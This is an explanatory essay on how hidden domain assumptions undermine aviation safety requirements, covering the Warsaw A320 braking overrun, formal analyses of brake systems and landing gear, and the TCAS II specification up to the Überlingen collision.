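- *Wheel brakes*, in their normal mode, work once the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 0.8 V₀, where V₀ is a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the touchdown was very light, and the left strut did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing. Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, explains why in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimates that at 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes, leaving 7.3 tonnes on the landing gear. That was enough to compress one strut but not both, which together need 12.6 tonnes.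 The load reached that level only when the aircraft had slowed to about 143 knots. He calculates that the braking would have started about four seconds late even if the wings had been level.

The spoilers would normally have removed this lift, but they could not extend until the struts compressed, and the lift was preventing that. Wheel speed could also release the spoilers, but the light load interfered with this too. The runway was under about 3 mm of water and the tyres were worn. Leyman concludes that the tyres aquaplaned, riding on a film of water without gripping the runway, and so did not spin up to the required speed.

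### Which assumptions failed

Written as a requirement, the purpose of this logic is roughly as follows.

- R: when the crew select a braking device, it works if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

The specification S consists of the three conditions above, which mention only the crew's selections and sensor readings. Jackson counts the landing gear and the runway as part of an avionics system's environment, so deriving R from S takes assumptions about both:

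- W1: if the aircraft is on the runway, both main struts carry enough weight to compress.
- W2: if the aircraft is on the runway at landing speed, the wheels on both main legs quickly spin up to nearly its ground speed.
- W3: if the aircraft is in the air, the struts stay extended and the wheels are not turning fast.

Together with S, the first assumption implies that the spoilers and reversers unlock on landing. The second implies that the brakes unlock too, and it provides the alternative route for unlocking the spoilers. The third implies that all three stay locked in flight. The derivation is valid, but two of its premises were false at Warsaw.

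| Assumption | At Warsaw | Result under S |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | False for 9 seconds, because of high lift and a banked touchdown | Reversers locked, and the spoilers' first condition unmet |
| W2 | False for about 13 seconds, because of aquaplaning and the late contact on the left | Brakes ineffective, and the spoilers' second condition unmet |
| W3 | True | No device deployed in the air |

The investigators found that the aircraft had been serviceable, and each device started working once the sensor readings met its condition. A proof that the software implemented S would have been correct, even though the aircraft went over the bank.

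One could defend W1 by denying that the aircraft was on the runway, since it had only one main leg down and its wings were carrying almost nine-tenths of its weight. Jackson describes this problem with designations, and "on the runway" has no sharp boundary during a touchdown. If the phrase means "resting on both main legs", the spoilers and reversers met the requirement at Warsaw, and only the wheel brakes, which started about four seconds after the left leg touched down, still violated it. But the requirement is then of little use, because the crew wanted to stop before the runway ended and R was only a means to that.

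Engineers could instead narrow W1 until it was true. By Leyman's figures, it holds if the wings are level and the extra speed is no more than about 23 knots. Pilots would then have to stay within those limits. Lufthansa allowed 20 extra knots, which left a margin of only 3 for gusts, while Airbus's manual allowed 15, which left 8. Lufthansa's normal practice in a crosswind was apparently to touch down on one wheel, which breaks the level-wings condition.

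The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking system as a contributing factor. To estimate how much the delay contributed, Leyman modelled the landing and removed one factor at a time. Without the delay, but with everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just inside the runway, so even a perfect landing sensor would have left very little room. (His discussion gives 2,510 metres, but in his table that figure also assumes that the tyres did not aquaplane.) At Lufthansa's own limits for speed and tailwind, both struts would have compressed promptly and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. Leyman concludes that the crew's decisions, the design and the conditions were all potential causes and that singling out one of them is not useful, which seems right.

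### The textbook version

Requirements engineers usually tell a simpler story. Van Lamsweerde, who takes the example from a 1995 book by Michael Jackson, suggests that the accident may have come from one false domain property, namely that the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. Spelled out, the argument would be:

- R: braking is available if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.
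- S: braking is available if and only if the wheel sensor gives a signal.
- W: the wheel sensor gives a signal if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.

Aquaplaning makes the last clause false, so R no longer follows. The example is short and shows the effect of a false assumption, but it differs from the real logic in ways that matter to a designer. It has one sensor, whereas the A320 had two kinds, on two landing gear legs, and combined their signals differently for each device. According to the investigators, wheel speed did not affect the reversers, so a dry runway would not have unlocked them. An engineer who knew only the textbook version might propose adding weight sensors to the landing gear, which the A320 in effect already had.

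The actual logic is hard to determine because the published descriptions of it, including the one in Airbus's manual for pilots, disagree.

| Account | Spoilers | Reversers | Wheel brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Both struts compressed, or wheels on both main legs above 72 knots | Both struts compressed | Wheels on both main legs above 0.8 V₀ |
| Leyman | Both main legs down, or one down with wheel speed of at least 72 knots | Same as spoilers | Wheels at 80% of a reference speed |
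| Pilots' manual | Main gear touchdown, or a take-off run above 72 knots | A signal that the main gear has compressed | No wheel-speed condition for starting to brake |

The investigators also contradict themselves, because their narrative of the landing ties the wheel brakes to 72 knots while their description of the system rules this out. The differences between the accounts affect the explanation of the accident. Leyman holds that without aquaplaning the delay would not have occurred and the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,350 metres. This is plausible if, as in his version, one spinning wheel was enough to release the spoilers and reversers, but much less plausible if the spoilers needed wheels spinning on both sides and the reversers needed both struts compressed.

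### The pilots' manual as a specification

In *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (1995), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin treated the manual's few pages on braking as a specification and checked them as strictly as an engineer would check one for software. He first read the English closely, then redrew it using Leslie Lamport's predicate-action diagrams.

Each node in such a diagram is a state, defined by the values of a few chosen conditions, such as "spoilers armed" and "spoilers extended". Each arrow is an action that changes at least one of those values. The diagram must include every action that can change them and every state that can result. The diagrams translate directly into Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions, so software can check them, but a reader needs little more than "and", "or" and "not" to understand them.

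Some of the manual's sentences can be read in two ways. For example, the spoilers retract when the thrust levers "are set at idle" and the speed brake lever "is pushed down". "Is pushed down" can describe the lever's position or the act of pushing it. If the spoilers are still out when all the levers are already in place, the aircraft has a fault under the first reading, but under the second the pilot should move the levers away and back again.

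The list of ways to disarm the automatic brakes has a similar problem. "Or" follows only the first two of its five items, and the last item is that the aircraft has been in flight for ten seconds. If "or" applies throughout, any item disarms the system. If the last item must hold along with one of the others, pressing the pedals during a landing would not disarm it. Elsewhere, "operating" the parking-brake handle turns off all the other braking modes. Read literally, this includes releasing the handle, which would leave the aircraft with no braking mode.

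Ladkin also found an error in the mathematics. Writing v₀ for the speed at touchdown, as measured from the wheels, and a for the deceleration, the manual gives the aircraft's later speed as v₀ − a·t. That is correct only if a stays constant. Otherwise one must add up the deceleration over time:

v(t) = v₀ − ∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds

He doubts that the real computer used the cruder formula. But both versions depend on the moment of touchdown and the wheel speed at that moment, and he sees reason to believe the system measured neither accurately at Warsaw.

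The gaps in the manual became obvious only in the diagrams. It describes how normal braking gives way to the backup modes when hydraulic pressure fails, but not what happens when the pressure returns. It also omits how to stow the reversers, though it describes how to deploy them. The manual lists four braking modes, but Ladkin needed a fifth to complete the diagram, for normal braking without anti-skid, because the anti-skid system switches off below 20 knots. He labelled two arrows in his revised diagram with question marks because he could not guess from the text what would cause the change.

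Nobody has blamed these faults for the overrun. The part of the analysis most relevant to it is Ladkin's advice on naming variables. He recommends that engineers list every variable, identify those that represent something in the surroundings, and give each of these a counterpart whose name begins with "sensed". In the manual, the spoilers extend at "MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear), which a pilot would naturally take to mean the moment when the wheels meet the runway. In Ladkin's list, the variable is "sensed-MLG-touch-down?". *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, a shorter version of the work, gives Warsaw as an example of a gap between actual and sensed touchdown.

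Renaming a variable to "sensed touchdown" shows readers that there is an assumption to check, but not when the sensed value will be wrong. Even a complete and unambiguous diagram with that label is equally consistent with W1 being true or false. Ladkin expects crews to find such diagrams at least as readable as the manual. This is likely for the simpler ones, but he reports no trial with pilots.

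### Refining goals and looking for obstacles

Requirements engineers have a more systematic way to find such assumptions and the ways they fail. In *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003) demonstrate their method, KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), on a nuclear plant's emergency cooling system.

The engineer starts from a broad goal, here that the plant's coolant system stays effective, and asks how to achieve it and what could defeat it. Loss of coolant would defeat it, so a further goal is to inject water if and only if the plant is losing coolant. The engineer keeps splitting goals until one agent, meaning a person, a device or a program, can take responsibility for each. An agent can take on a goal only if it can observe and control everything the goal mentions. The injection software can't observe a loss of coolant but can read the water pressure,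 so the engineer splits the goal in two:

- an accuracy goal: the plant is losing coolant if and only if the water pressure is low;
- a goal for the software: the injection signal is on if and only if the water pressure is low.

In KAOS, a "requirement" is a goal that a single program is responsible for, though it would be part of S in the formula W, S ⊢ R. An "expectation" is a goal that a person or device in the surroundings is responsible for, and it belongs in W. In the example, pressure can also be low during normal start-up or cool-down, when an injection would be unwanted. The software can't observe these phases either, so the engineer adds a button to block the injection and expects the operator to press it only at the right times.

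First drafts of such goals are usually too optimistic. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, put many missing requirements down to poor anticipation of what could go wrong. KAOS therefore includes a search for obstacles. With Dom for the known properties of the surroundings, a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if:

O, Dom ⊨ ¬G  and  Dom ⊭ ¬O

The first part means that G must fail if O occurs, and the second means that nothing known about the surroundings rules O out. As with the car's handbrake, the engineer negates a goal or assumption and works backwards through the known properties to find the causes. Experts judge how likely and how serious each cause is.

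Negating the expectation about the button gives the obstacle that an operator presses it at the wrong time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier partly address this by having the software ignore the button above a pressure that the plant never reaches during a normal start-up or cool-down.

### Whether the method would have found the wet runway

For the A320, the broad goal is that the aircraft stops before the runway ends. One subgoal is that the spoilers extend, once the crew select them, if and only if the aircraft is on the runway. The computers can't observe that directly, so the engineer needs an accuracy goal connecting it to the sensors. Let C_L and C_R mean that the left and right struts have compressed, and let V_L and V_R be the wheel speeds in knots on each side. On the investigators' account of the logic, half of that goal is:

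□ (OnRunway → (C_L ∧ C_R) ∨ (V_L > 72 ∧ V_R > 72))

Its negation is:

◇ (OnRunway ∧ (¬C_L ∨ ¬C_R) ∧ (V_L ≤ 72 ∨ V_R ≤ 72))

This step is mechanical and needs no hindsight. The result describes a landing in which at least one strut stays extended and the wheels on at least one side turn too slowly, as happened at Warsaw.

Finding a cause takes knowledge of aircraft. To identify aquaplaning, the engineer needs to know that a lightly loaded tyre on standing water may not spin up. Standing water was a familiar hazard in 1993, and the A320's operations manual already gave landing distances for a runway under 6 mm of it. The engineer also needs to know that a fast aircraft with its flaps fully down keeps much of its lift after touchdown, which Leyman describes as common to all low-winged airliners. A simpler obstacle can occur without rain. If one main leg stays off the ground, its strut does not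 compress and its wheels do not spin up, so both conditions fail together.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that the search is complete only relative to the properties the engineers know. Here the relevant properties were available, so a careful team would probably have written down the wet-runway obstacle. They might not have acted on it, however, because each of the spoilers' two conditions looks like a backup for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the struts stay extended on one fast landing in a thousand, and that the wheels fail to spin up on one in a thousand. If these failures were independent, they would coincide once in a million landings, and an expert might reasonably dismiss the risk. But excess speed keeps weight off the landing gear, which makes both failures more likely, so they could coincide far more often. The formula also has no term for how long the condition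 lasts, and engineers needed a calculation like Leyman's to show that the delay could use up a quarter of the runway.

The published uses of the case don't settle the matter, because van Lamsweerde wrote about it after the accident, when he already knew which assumption to negate. A fair test would be to give the 1980s design to engineers who had never heard of the Warsaw overrun.

Even if the designers had found the obstacle, they would still have had to choose a remedy. On the later A330 and A340, one main leg and the nose leg are enough to trigger the braking sequence. Leyman heard informally that Lufthansa told its pilots to use less flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus later added logic to partially reduce lift at touchdown, which helps to make W1 true. Designers could also let the crew override the lock, but R would then depend on the new assumption that no pilot ever uses the override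 in the air.

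## An aircraft wheel brake written as contracts

The A320's braking logic relied on assumptions about the runway, but the parts of a braking system also rely on assumptions about each other. For example, a wheel brake may work as intended only if two hydraulic circuits never feed it at the same time. In contract-based design, engineers give each component a contract that states what it may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee if those assumptions hold. They try to prove that the components' contracts together imply the contract of the whole system.

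Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, applied this method to an airliner's wheel brakes in 2014 and 2015. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues describe the work briefly in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* and give the full results in a 2015 technical report, *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system*.

### The informal document

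The brakes come from AIR6110, a document that the standards body SAE released in 2011. It shows manufacturers how to follow two industry guidelines that the US aviation regulator accepts as a way to comply with its rules. Its example is an imaginary airliner, the S18, with 300 to 350 seats and eight braked wheels. The document describes the development of the plane's brakes informally, in prose and diagrams.

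Normally, the pilot's pedals send electrical signals to a computer, which opens each wheel's valve in the "green" hydraulic circuit. If the green circuit loses pressure, a selector valve switches to the "blue" circuit, where the pedals work the valves mechanically. If the blue pump fails too, an accumulator (a reserve of pressurised fluid) takes over. AIR6110 reaches its final design in four steps.

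- *Arch1* has one computer and one hydraulic circuit, backed by the accumulator.
- *Arch2* has two computers and two circuits.
- *Arch3* replaces the two computers with a single two-channel one, which costs less and is easier to maintain.
- *Arch4* moves the accumulator and adds a signal that tells the selector valve whether the computer is working.

The team added a fifth, Arch2bis, which combines the computers of Arch2 with the hydraulics of Arch4.

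### From English to temporal logic

The team formalised five of the document's safety requirements. In aviation, "extremely remote" means a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and "extremely improbable" means at most 10⁻⁹. V1 is the speed above which a pilot should not abandon a take-off.

| Requirement in AIR6110 | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Losing all wheel braking during landing or an abandoned take-off is extremely remote | Never a loss of all wheel braking |
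| Losing braking on one side, together with the rudder or nose-wheel steering, in the same phases is extremely remote | Never a loss of braking on one side |
| Uncommanded braking that locks all wheels before V1 is extremely remote | Never uncommanded braking with all wheels locked |
| Uncommanded braking of all wheels after V1 is extremely improbable | Never uncommanded braking of all wheels |
| Undetected, uncommanded braking of one wheel without locking during take-off is extremely improbable | Never uncommanded braking of a wheel without locking |

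The team left the probabilities for a later stage. It dropped the flight phases because the model had too little information about them, and it did not model the rudder, the steering or any means of detecting that a brake is applying force. Each omission makes the requirement stricter, since a brake that never engages without a command also never does so undetected during take-off. But some of the original distinctions disappear. Without V1, the third requirement follows from the fourth.

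The study did not model other parts of the brakes' purpose: automatic braking, holding a parked aircraft still, and stopping the wheels spinning as they retract. The document's requirement for two independent sources of hydraulic pressure appears in the layout of the later architectures but is not among the five top-level safety contracts.

### One requirement from the aircraft to a valve

AIR6110 starts from the aircraft's function of providing control on the ground. Part of that is slowing down, which requires a primary stopping force, which comes from the wheel brakes. Brakes that can stop an aircraft can also engage at the wrong time, hence the requirement about a single wheel. For wheel 1, on the left, the contract assumes nothing and guarantees:

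□ ¬(left pedal up ∧ ground speed > 0 ∧ braking force on wheel 1 > 0 ∧ wheel 1 rolling)

To prove this, engineers derive it from the contracts of the parts. Let the whole system have assumption A and guarantee G, and let part i have Aᵢ and Gᵢ. A part that meets its contract makes Aᵢ → Gᵢ true. Two kinds of check are then necessary:

- *Guarantee check.* The parts together deliver what the whole promises: A, (A₁ → G₁), …, (Aₙ → Gₙ) ⊢ G.
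- *Environment check.* For each part i, the whole's assumption and the other parts' contracts ensure what that part assumes: A, (Aⱼ → Gⱼ) for every j other than i ⊢ Aᵢ.

If all the checks succeed, the parts' contracts refine the whole's contract, meaning that the whole's contract allows every behaviour they allow. Engineers repeat the process on each part until they reach components simple enough to program directly, and a model checker then checks each program against its contract. The refinement checks resemble the satisfaction argument W, S ⊢ R, except that many of a part's domain assumptions are now guarantees by its neighbours, so engineers can prove them without fieldwork.

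For wheel 1 in the two-circuit designs, a simplified version of the argument is:

1. The pedal sensor signals "pressed" only if the pilot is pressing the left pedal.
2. The computer commands braking only if it receives that signal.
3. The wheel's green valve passes pressure only on the computer's command, and its blue valve only when the pedal pushes it.
4. Each of the brake's two pistons exerts force only under pressure, and the brake applies the greater of the two forces.

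With the pedal up, both valves are shut and both pistons exert zero force. The greater of zero and zero is zero, so the contract holds. At the bottom of this chain, the contract for a general valve with both kinds of command also assumes nothing, and guarantees:

□ ((electrical command ∨ mechanical command) ∧ pressure in > 0 ↔ pressure out > 0)

The valve's program is one line long. It sets the outgoing pressure equal to the incoming pressure if there is a command, and to zero otherwise.

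### The misplaced accumulator

The models are fairly large. The last column gives the time that the contract checks took on one processor core.

| Architecture | Components | Contracts | Possible faults | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch1 | 100 | 121 | 170 | 1,428 |
| Arch2 | 168 | 129 | 261 | 103 |
| Arch2bis | 168 | 129 | 261 | 34 |
| Arch3 | 169 | 142 | 261 | 74 |
| Arch4 | 169 | 142 | 261 | 31 |

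The fastest method took between 57 and 159 seconds to check each model as a single block, so using contracts saved time on every architecture except the simplest. Bozzano and colleagues suspect that some of the contracts for Arch1 were too strong, or that the contracts beneath them were too weak.

All five architectures passed. The team then added another requirement from AIR6110, that the blue circuit must not operate while the green one is in use. They expressed this as an assumption of each wheel brake that pressure never arrives from both circuits at once. Arch2 now failed the environment check. In the tool's counterexample, the blue pump loses its supply while the green circuit is still working. The accumulator releases its fluid, and nothing blocks the flow because the accumulator is downstream of the selector valve. When the pilot presses the right pedal, the brake on wheel 8 receives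 pressure from both circuits.

AIR6110 reports this flaw only in Arch3, where a simulation revealed it and led to Arch4. But Arch2 has the same hydraulics, so the cost comparison that led to Arch3 started from a faulty design. Arch2bis, with the accumulator moved, passed the stricter check.

According to the longer report, the team already knew about the flaw in Arch3 and strengthened the contracts to see whether Arch2, which had passed every check until then, shared it. The shorter paper presents the discovery as a result of formal verification. As with the search for obstacles after the Warsaw overrun, someone had to write the relevant sentence. Formal verification then showed very efficiently how the design could violate it.

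Building the model also exposed gaps in the document. Its diagram for Arch2 merges the two computers' commands through an OR gate, which would pass on bad commands from a failed computer. The team substituted a switch that accepts commands only from a working computer. This was a sensible repair, but it means the proofs for Arch2 cover a slightly different design from the one in AIR6110.

### Fault trees and probabilities

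The proofs so far assume that no component fails. The original requirements are about probabilities, so the team used a tool that adds possible failures to each component, such as a valve that sticks open. The tool then searches for minimal cut sets, which are combinations of faults that violate a contract and contain no unnecessary fault. A fault tree collects these sets for one violation. The team ran 3,150 searches, and 61 hit the time limit.

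| Violation | Highest acceptable probability | Arch1 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all braking | 10⁻⁷ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Loss of braking on one side | 10⁻⁷ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Uncommanded braking, all wheels locked | 10⁻⁷ | No set of five or fewer faults | No set of five or fewer faults |
| Uncommanded braking of all wheels | 10⁻⁹ | 2.50 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.50 × 10⁻¹¹ |
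| Uncommanded braking of one wheel | 10⁻⁹ | 9.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ |

In Arch1, any of 17 single faults in the computer can cause a loss of all braking, because nothing stops a failed computer from sending anti-skid commands, which release the brakes. The later designs have no such single fault. However, their redundancy makes uncommanded braking of one wheel slightly more likely, because each brake has a second piston that can jam with the brake on.

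Moving the accumulator doesn't change any of these probabilities at this precision, but it removes many of the rarer combinations of faults. Arch2 has 38 sets of four faults that brake all the wheels without a command, and Arch2bis has 2. The other 36 all involve the accumulator's position, so a careful reader of the fault trees could have found the flaw without the extra requirement.

Some of the probabilities are lower bounds because the searches for larger sets of faults did not finish, but this matters little. The later designs have 261 possible faults, each with a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the faults are independent, all combinations of five or more add less than 10⁻¹¹ in total.

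More seriously, even the final design misses two of the five targets, one by a factor of 100 and the other by 120,000. Bozzano and colleagues attribute this to conditions they left out, and still conclude that the design meets all five requirements after the change to Arch3. Their explanation is convincing for the loss of braking on one side. The S18 would meet that target if it also lost its rudder or steering in fewer than one in 100 of those cases. To meet the single-wheel target, a detector would have to miss fewer than one case in 120,000. But one of the nine single faults behind that figure is a pedal sensor sending wrong data, which the team lists as undetected. The analysis therefore does not show that the brakes meet the single-wheel requirement, although they may.

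The input probabilities are also rough. AIR6110 gives a probability for the failure of a whole computer, and the team divided nearly all of it equally among 24 parts. The team also split each component's probability equally among the ways it can fail, although a valve is much more likely to stick shut than to open by mistake.

### Who judged the translation

The modellers translated the requirements themselves. Experts on brake systems supplied background knowledge needed to understand AIR6110, and discussed the resulting diagrams and fault trees with the modellers. Neither account describes a separate review of the formal requirements. The team did add two sanity checks for each wheel. The first is that the wheel brakes only if the pilot has commanded it. The second is that the wheel brakes whenever the pilot commands it, unless the anti-skid system intervenes. The second check is important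 because brakes that never worked would satisfy all three contracts against uncommanded braking.

At least one contract does not quite match the English requirement it translates. The contract about losing braking on one side also fails in some cases where the whole system loses pressure. If the left wheels are skidding, the anti-skid system has already released their brakes, so in the model only the right side loses braking. The team noticed this in the fault trees and left it for future work.

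The modelled environment is also simple. Pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, the accumulator never runs out, and a wheel locks when the braking force exceeds 8, a threshold the team chose arbitrarily. While the aircraft is moving, any unbroken wheel turns if no braking force is applied to it. The model therefore cannot represent a wet runway like the one at Warsaw, and proving that the brakes apply force does not prove that the aircraft stops.

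### One landing-gear requirement in several notations

Different notations also lead people to include different things. *The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)* (Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues, 2019) surveys 22 ways of writing requirements, from restricted English to set theory, and illustrates many of them with the same landing gear. Under one requirement, R11bis, if the pilot pushes a handle down and it stays down, the gear must eventually be locked down and the doors closed.

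In temporal logic, the survey's version is roughly:

□ (□ handle down → ◇□ (gear extended ∧ doors closed))

This formula sets no time limit, so gear that came down an hour after landing would satisfy it. The inner "□ handle down" also means that the handle stays down forever, but on a real aircraft the pilot raises it after the next take-off. The condition is then never true, and the formula holds even if the gear never moves. To make the check meaningful, Bruel and colleagues have to give the "up" event a lower priority, so that the handle eventually stays down for good. They have to reverse the priority to check the matching requirement for retraction.

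FORM-L, a language for modelling physical systems, handles both problems. The FORM-L version requires the gear to be down and the doors closed within 15 seconds of the handle going down, unless the handle goes up again or the system fails first. Unlike the temporal formula, it does not require the gear to stay down afterwards.

Alloy, a language based on first-order logic, has no built-in operators for time. The survey therefore rewords the requirement: if the handle remains down, three transitions are enough to extend the gear and close the doors. A transition is one step of the model, and the requirement doesn't specify its length in seconds.

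The English is vague enough to allow all three versions. *AutoReq* (Naumchev, Meyer and colleagues, 2017), a paper by many of the same people, gives another translation into temporal logic, without the second □ inside the brackets, so the gear has to be down only for a moment. It notes that the requirement is about reaching a state, not keeping it, and adds a separate requirement that the gear stay extended while the handle is down.

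They also add a time limit. For illustration, they assume that the doors take 12 units of time to open and 8 to close, and that the gear takes 5 to extend, so they require the whole sequence to finish within 25. They wrote this requirement as a routine in the programming language Eiffel and used a program prover to check a published model of the landing gear against it. The proof failed. If the pilot pushed the handle down just after the gear had retracted, while the doors were still closing, the model did nothing until the pilot pulled the handle up again. One of the people who had published the model confirmed the error.

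The prover could find this mistake because it was in the model and the requirement was correct. The survey also contains mistakes in the requirements. R12bis requires the gear to retract eventually if the handle goes up and stays up. In the version for a method that some of the survey's authors developed, raising the handle leads to the gear being extended, and the explanation beneath repeats the error. A correct controller would fail a check against this version, while one that lowered the gear when the pilot raised the handle would pass.

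The version for VDM, one of the oldest formal methods, also contains a slip. The English forbids the gear from starting to retract while the handle is down, and from starting to extend while the handle is up. The VDM text instead forbids the gear from being in the retracted position while the handle is down, or in the extended position while the handle is up. Initially the gear is extended and the handle is down, so under the VDM rule the pilot could not raise the handle unless the gear began to move in the same instant.

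Bruel and colleagues recommend that projects employ analysts who can translate formal requirements back into ordinary language for the system's users. For example, a pilot told that raising the handle extends the gear would object at once, even without knowing formal logic.

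## Airborne collision avoidance: from written intent to a cost function

Bruel and colleagues wanted analysts to translate formal requirements back into English so that pilots could check them. In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, tried to make that translation unnecessary by writing a formal specification that pilots could read. It described TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots when another aircraft gets dangerously close.

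TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance and altitude. If an aircraft may become a threat, the pilots hear a traffic advisory ("Traffic, Traffic"). If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, which instructs them, for example, to climb, descend or level off. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) recounts that the US Congress made TCAS mandatory after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. All large passenger and cargo aircraft now have to carry it.

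The purpose of an airborne collision avoidance system is to prevent mid-air collisions without needless alarms. These aims conflict because a system that warns earlier also warns more often about aircraft that would have passed safely. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) treats the elimination of near misses as a goal rather than a requirement, because no system can achieve it completely. "Minimise near misses" would be no better as a requirement, because nobody could tell when a system had reached the minimum. "Reduce near misses" is measurable, but someone has to decide how large a reduction justifies the cost and the alarms.

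TCAS II makes this trade-off mainly through time. It estimates tau, the number of seconds until the two aircraft are closest:

τ = 3600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots

Two airliners 7.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. The formula works badly for slow approaches. An aircraft only 0.2 nautical miles away and closing at 20 knots has a tau of 36 seconds, so the designers added a distance limit. A setting called the sensitivity level adjusts the thresholds, and a higher level gives more protection but also more unnecessary alarms.

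Once TCAS II identifies a threat, it projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. It models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g*, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough separation.

### A formal specification that pilots could read

Before 1990, the most detailed statement of what TCAS II should do was about 300 pages of informal, low-level pseudocode. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found it hard to certify equipment without proper requirements, so a committee from industry and government began writing them in English. Leveson's group started a formal version as an experiment. The committee preferred the formal version, adopted it as the official specification and dropped the English one.

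The group represented TCAS II as a state machine, in which the system is always in one of a set of states and moves between them under stated conditions. The model has at least 10⁴⁰ states, but the group fitted the diagrams onto five pages by nesting states and running them in parallel. The model mostly describes how the box should respond to its inputs, which is S in W, S ⊢ R, but it also includes some of W. For instance, the modelled radio altimeter can fail by sending zeros or sticking on one value, while still reporting that it is working.

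Leveson's group first used predicate logic to write the conditions for moving between states. The reviewers, who included pilots, airline staff and equipment makers, found this unreadable and told the group to come up with something else, so the group switched to tables. The one below gives the conditions under which TCAS II reclassifies an aircraft from a threat to "other traffic".

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
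|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has stopped reporting its altitude | T | T | T | · |
| Its bearing is valid | F | · | T | · |
| Its range is valid | · | F | T | · |
| It counts as nearby traffic | · | · | F | · |
| It counts as a potential threat | · | · | F | · |
| It is on the ground | · | · | · | T |

The reader goes down one column at a time. T means the condition must be true, F that it must be false, and a dot that it doesn't matter. If every entry in at least one column matches, the reclassification happens. After a ten-minute lesson, aviation experts quickly found errors in the group's first version. The dots helped because reviewers had to consider whether a condition really was irrelevant.

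Reviewers could judge whether a rule looked right, but often nobody knew why it was there. Leveson and colleagues had worked backwards from the pseudocode, and report that "the intent was missing" from it. For more than 15 years, programmers had made changes in the way that altered the least code, and few people had written down their reasons. The group could not always tell a requirement from an accident of programming. They started with a simple model but had to complicate it to match equipment already in service, including what they considered errors and poor decisions. A program could therefore satisfy the official specification by reproducing an old mistake.

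### Recording the reasons

Leveson's answer was the intent specification, which she illustrates with TCAS II in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*. Each of its seven levels gives the reasons for the level below. Level 0 contains the project's plans, and level 1 contains the system's goals, constraints and assumptions. Level 2 contains the design principles, and level 3 contains the exact logic, in tables like the one above. Levels 4 and 5 cover the detailed design and the code, and level 6 covers operation. Links connect each statement to the statements that explain it and to those that implement it.

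TCAS II must protect aircraft closing horizontally at up to 1,200 knots. This figure assumes that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them meeting head-on close at twice that speed. Because the assumption is recorded, an engineer can see at once that the figure needs to change if faster airliners appear. Leveson observes that without such a note, numbers like this become "gospel" and people are afraid to touch them.

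One rule, about reversing an instruction, runs through three levels:

- *Hazard.* TCAS causes or contributes to a near mid-air collision.
- *Level 1, constraint SC.7.* TCAS must not create near misses that would not have happened without it.
- *Level 1, constraint SC.7.2.* TCAS must reverse a displayed advisory only extremely rarely.
- *Level 2, principle 2.51.* In most encounters TCAS keeps its advisory until the end. It may have to reverse if the two aircraft lose radio contact at the critical moment and both choose the same direction.
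- *Level 3.* A condition called "Reversal-Provides-More-Separation" gives the logic for a reversal.

Normally, the two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both units select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse. This tie-break works only if the numbers differ, and one of the level 1 assumptions is that every aircraft has a legal identification number.

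A programmer who wants to change the reversal condition can follow the links upwards and learn that it exists to stop TCAS causing a collision. But a link records only that one statement is relevant to another, which is much weaker than a satisfaction argument. Nobody has derived SC.7.2 from the logic beneath it, and nobody could, because "extremely rare" has no agreed meaning. Leveson calls the constraint vague and untestable, and says she found no definition of the phrase in any of the TCAS documents she could obtain. She wrote the top two levels as an experiment after the system was built, so the example is not evidence that intent specifications improve a design in progress.

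### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, which issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the freighter to descend. This would have separated them, but an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller's instruction while the freighter's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

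The two units had chosen compatible directions, as the specification required. The failure was in a domain assumption, listed as EA7 in Leveson's TCAS specification, that the other aircraft "will not make an abrupt maneuver that thwarts the TCAS escape maneuver". No software on the freighter could ensure this. Leveson notes that the assumption constrains pilots and air traffic control, so airlines and aviation authorities have to enforce it through procedures and training.

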